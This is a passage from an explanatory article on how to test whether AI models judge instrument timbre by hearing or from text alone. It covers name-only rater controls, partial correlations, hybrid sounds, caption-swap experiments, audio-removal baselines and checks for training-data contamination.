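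Where books differ from listeners' ratings, a model whose ratings match the books has probably learned the convention. The test is fair only if the prompt describes what the listeners heard, including that the sounds were equally loud, which the prompt given to ChatGPT left out.

If a model's ratings match those of listeners rather than the books, it must have some other source, but that source could still be text. Concert reviews may describe instruments differently from textbooks, and a recent model's training data may include the listening study. Famous disagreements are therefore especially poor test items. Any large model released in the past few years has probably been trained on accounts of the blind tests of Stradivaris, and can report their results without any information about how a violin sounds.

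### Sounds that no text describes

Researchers can also use sounds that have no name or reputation. Siedenburg and colleagues made such sounds for their 2016 study by combining recordings of instruments. They split each recording into 24 frequency bands, then made each band of one sound rise and fall in loudness as the same band of another sound did. Some of the source sounds were mixtures of bands from four instruments.

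Fifteen musicians listened to 70 of these hybrids and tried to identify them. Unfamiliar sounds were hard to make. For 29 of the hybrids, most of the musicians' choices were ordinary instruments from their list, usually one of the two used to make the hybrid. They mainly chose "unidentifiable" for only 13.

The researchers used the 14 least familiar hybrids in the similarity task. Musicians agreed about these about as much as they did about real instruments, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.6 to 0.8, so the ratings are consistent enough for a model to predict. A statistical model that used only acoustic measurements, with weights fitted to the real instruments, explained 57% of the variance in the ratings of the hybrids. If a multimodal model's ratings match people's on real instruments but explain far less than 57% of the variance on hybrids, it was probably recognising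 the instruments and answering from what it had read about them.

Mixing hybrids and real instruments in one list would be a mistake. When a pair contained one of each, the correlation between two musicians' ratings fell to about 0.3, which lowers the best score any model could reach.

A text-trained model can take this test only if the prompt describes the hybrid, for example by giving its measurements. A good result would then show that the model can map physical quantities to the words people use, which is more than repeating what people say about oboes but is still not hearing.

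### Changing the name or the description

The dyed-wine experiment changed only the wine's color, and researchers can likewise change one cue at a time for a model. A prompt could describe a low note with strong odd multiples of its lowest frequency and call it a bass clarinet, then give the same description and call it a trombone. If the rating for "woody" falls, the model is using the name. Researchers can also keep the name and change the description. If the rating doesn't change, the model is ignoring the description. Neither result is evidence about perception in a text-trained model, because the name and the description are both text. With a multimodal model, researchers can test perception by playing a trombone and labeling it a clarinet.

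Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, did something similar with captions. They wrote a correct caption for each of 400 ten-second excerpts of music with two instruments, such as a distorted guitar and a clean piano. They then swapped one property between the instruments in the caption, so that the guitar became clean and the piano distorted. The property was timbre in 140 excerpts, and in the others it was which instrument played the melody or which came in first.

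Four models that link text to sound, including LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP, had to match each excerpt to the right caption. Their accuracy, averaged over the three properties, was between 43% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. The models also placed the swapped caption closer to the original than they placed a paraphrase with the same meaning, so much of the problem lies in how they represent text. Their representations capture that a caption mentions distortion and a guitar, but barely capture that the guitar is the distorted one. When such a model matches a sound to a description of an instrument, the match may therefore depend only on which words appear rather than on which instrument they describe.

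### Raters who get only the name

A name-only control is a group of people who rate each instrument from its name and register without hearing a recording. They do the same task as a text-trained model, so their ratings show how well the task can be done from that information alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that name-only raters' averages correlate at 0.70 with those of listeners. Model C correlates at 0.60 with the listeners and 0.80 with the name-only raters. Model D correlates at 0.85 with the listeners and 0.70 with the name-only raters. Partial correlation measures how closely a model and the listeners agree once the part of each that the name-only ratings predict is gone. One way to calculate it is to predict both the model's and the listeners' ratings from the name-only ratings with straight lines, subtract the predictions, and correlate what is left over. A formula gives the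 same result:

partial r = (r_ML − r_MN × r_LN) / √((1 − r_MN²) × (1 − r_LN²))

M is the model, L the listeners and N the name-only raters. For model C, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.04, and the denominator is the square root of 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.43.

| Correlation (invented numbers) | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Model with listeners | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Model with name-only raters | 0.80 | 0.70 |
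| Name-only raters with listeners | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model with listeners, name-only ratings held constant | 0.09 | 0.71 |

Model C's ratings have a correlation of 0.60 with listeners' ratings, but they add almost nothing to what people can say from the name, and the name-only raters themselves reach 0.70. Model D agrees with the listeners about something that the name-only raters miss. If it accepts recordings, it is probably using them. If it is a text-trained model, its 0.71 should make researchers suspicious, because it did better than people who know the instruments, and the listeners' ratings could have been in its training data.

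Noise can distort the result in either direction. Noisy name-only ratings predict less than they should, so controlling for them leaves in some of the convention it should remove. Suppose the figures for model C are the true correlations and two name-only raters correlate at 0.20, as two listeners did in the study by Reymore and colleagues. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four such raters has a reliability of 0.50. The name-only ratings' correlation with the model then falls from 0.80 to 0.57, their correlation with the listeners' ratings falls from 0.70 to 0.49, and the partial correlation between the model and the listeners rises from 0.09 to 0.45. The model would seem to add a good deal beyond convention when it adds almost nothing. With 50 name-only raters, the partial correlation would be 0.17.

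Noise in the listeners' averages or in the model's ratings has the opposite effect. If the listeners' averages had a reliability of 0.50, model D's partial correlation would drop from 0.71 to 0.41. The remedy is to use many raters in both groups or to correct each correlation for noise before calculating the partial one. Estimates from only 24 sounds are also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about -0.33 to 0.49 for a partial correlation of 0.09, and from about 0.41 to 0.87 for one of 0.71.

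The 243 musicians who rated imagined instruments are only a partly suitable control, because their ratings leave out register and most of the listeners were not musicians. A better check on ChatGPT's ratings of "brassy" would be to collect new name-only ratings for the same 24 notes from the same kind of people as the listeners.

Most people who rate a trumpet from its name alone have heard one, which a text-trained model has not. Their ratings combine convention with memories of sound, so controlling for those ratings removes the influence of both. The control can show that a model's ratings contain no more information than people's name-only ratings, but not whether the two sets of ratings come from the same source. To test that, researchers would need raters who have never heard the instruments.

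### Removing the recording

For a multimodal model, the simplest test is to remove the recording and ask the same question again. Whatever score remains comes from the text prior, which is how well the model can do from the wording alone.

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, using eight models that accept audio and three widely used sets of questions about recordings. One question asks what makes a "moo" sound, which people can answer without hearing the recording. They also tested the text models on which the eight are based. The table gives the average percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

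| Question set | With recording | Without recording | Original text model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

On average the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores without hearing anything, but a model that guessed at random would also keep part of its score. The models kept about 45% of their advantage over random guessing on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. The MMAR figure may be even lower, because 17.1% of MMAR's questions have only two options, which makes guessing easier. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports this percentage and also finds that text-only models beat one older audio model, Qwen-Audio-Chat, on both MMAU and MMAR.

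The recording mattered more for some subjects than others. On MMAU's music questions, the average score was 65.9% with the recording and 47.1% without it. On MMAU-Pro's questions about everyday sounds, it was 44.5% with the recording and 41.6% without it.

Foo and colleagues also measured audio reliance, or how much of a recording the models need. They cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. Of the questions that models got right only with the recording, 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole clip. This probably understates how often models need the whole clip, since a question counted as answerable from a piece if the model got it right with any one of them. Five independent guesses among four options would include a right one 76% of the time. The averages are better evidence, and on MMAU's music questions models scored 64.6% with half the clip,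 almost the same as with all of it. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a piece of music, though this is not a problem for rating a two-second note.

The control should be the same model without audio, because the text model it was built on usually does worse. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU with no recording, while its underlying text model scored 45.5%. Foo and colleagues conclude that training on audio also makes models better at answering from the wording of the questions. They left the recording out entirely because earlier work had found that even silence can change a model's answers. *Are you really listening?* (2025) replaced the recordings in a music quiz with random noise, and only two models did significantly worse, both still well above chance. In a revised version of the quiz, text-only models fell to near chance, so better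 questions can remove much of the problem.

Comparing the two scores can still mislead, as an experiment by Cheng and Lerch shows. Without playing any music, they gave Qwen2-Audio the original and swapped captions and asked which was more likely. On timbre it chose correctly 68.2% of the time, presumably because distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos. With the music it scored 63.9%, which suggests that hearing the excerpt slightly reduced its accuracy.

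Cheng and Lerch then split the caption pairs by whether the model had chosen correctly without the music. On timbre, the model with the music was right on 65% of the pairs it had got right before and 62% of those it had got wrong. It did not simply repeat its earlier answers, and it still did better than guessing. On the order in which instruments enter, the figures were 92% and 38%, so it mostly repeated its earlier choice. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the model judged one caption at a time as a yes-or-no question with the music but chose between two captions without it.

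Cheng and Lerch also designed their test of entry order so that a model would gain nothing by always preferring the more plausible caption. They made 300 pairs of mixes that differ only in which of two instruments starts first, so each caption was right for one mix and wrong for the other. All five models scored between 50% and 54%. A study of timbre could copy this by using two recordings of a flute, one with more breath noise, and asking which sounds more "airy". The instrument's name would be the same for both, so it couldn't help the model answer.

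### Checking the training text

All of these tests fail if the answers were in the model's training data. The easiest check is to compare the model's training cutoff with the study's publication date. That was enough for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but newer models may have been trained on the listening study or on a plain-language summary, published online in February 2025, of the work by Reymore and colleagues. According to the summary, all the instruments scored highest for "deep" in their low register, and "brassy" hardly varied between registers. Those two findings could improve a model's ratings even if none of the scores were in its training data.

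Another check is to ask the model for exact figures. If it gives 4.76 as the low cello's average rating for "deep", that figure was almost certainly in its training data. Failing to give the number proves little, since a model can learn the pattern of a table without being able to reproduce it.

The most reliable check is to collect ratings of new sounds, using the same scales and the same kind of listeners, and compare how well the model's ratings correlate with people's on the old and new sets. Collecting new ratings of the old sounds wouldn't help, because the averages of large groups are so stable that a model that had memorised the published averages would match the new ones too. If a model does much better on the old sounds than on the new ones, the most likely reason is that it memorised the published ratings, provided that the new sounds vary as much as the old ones.
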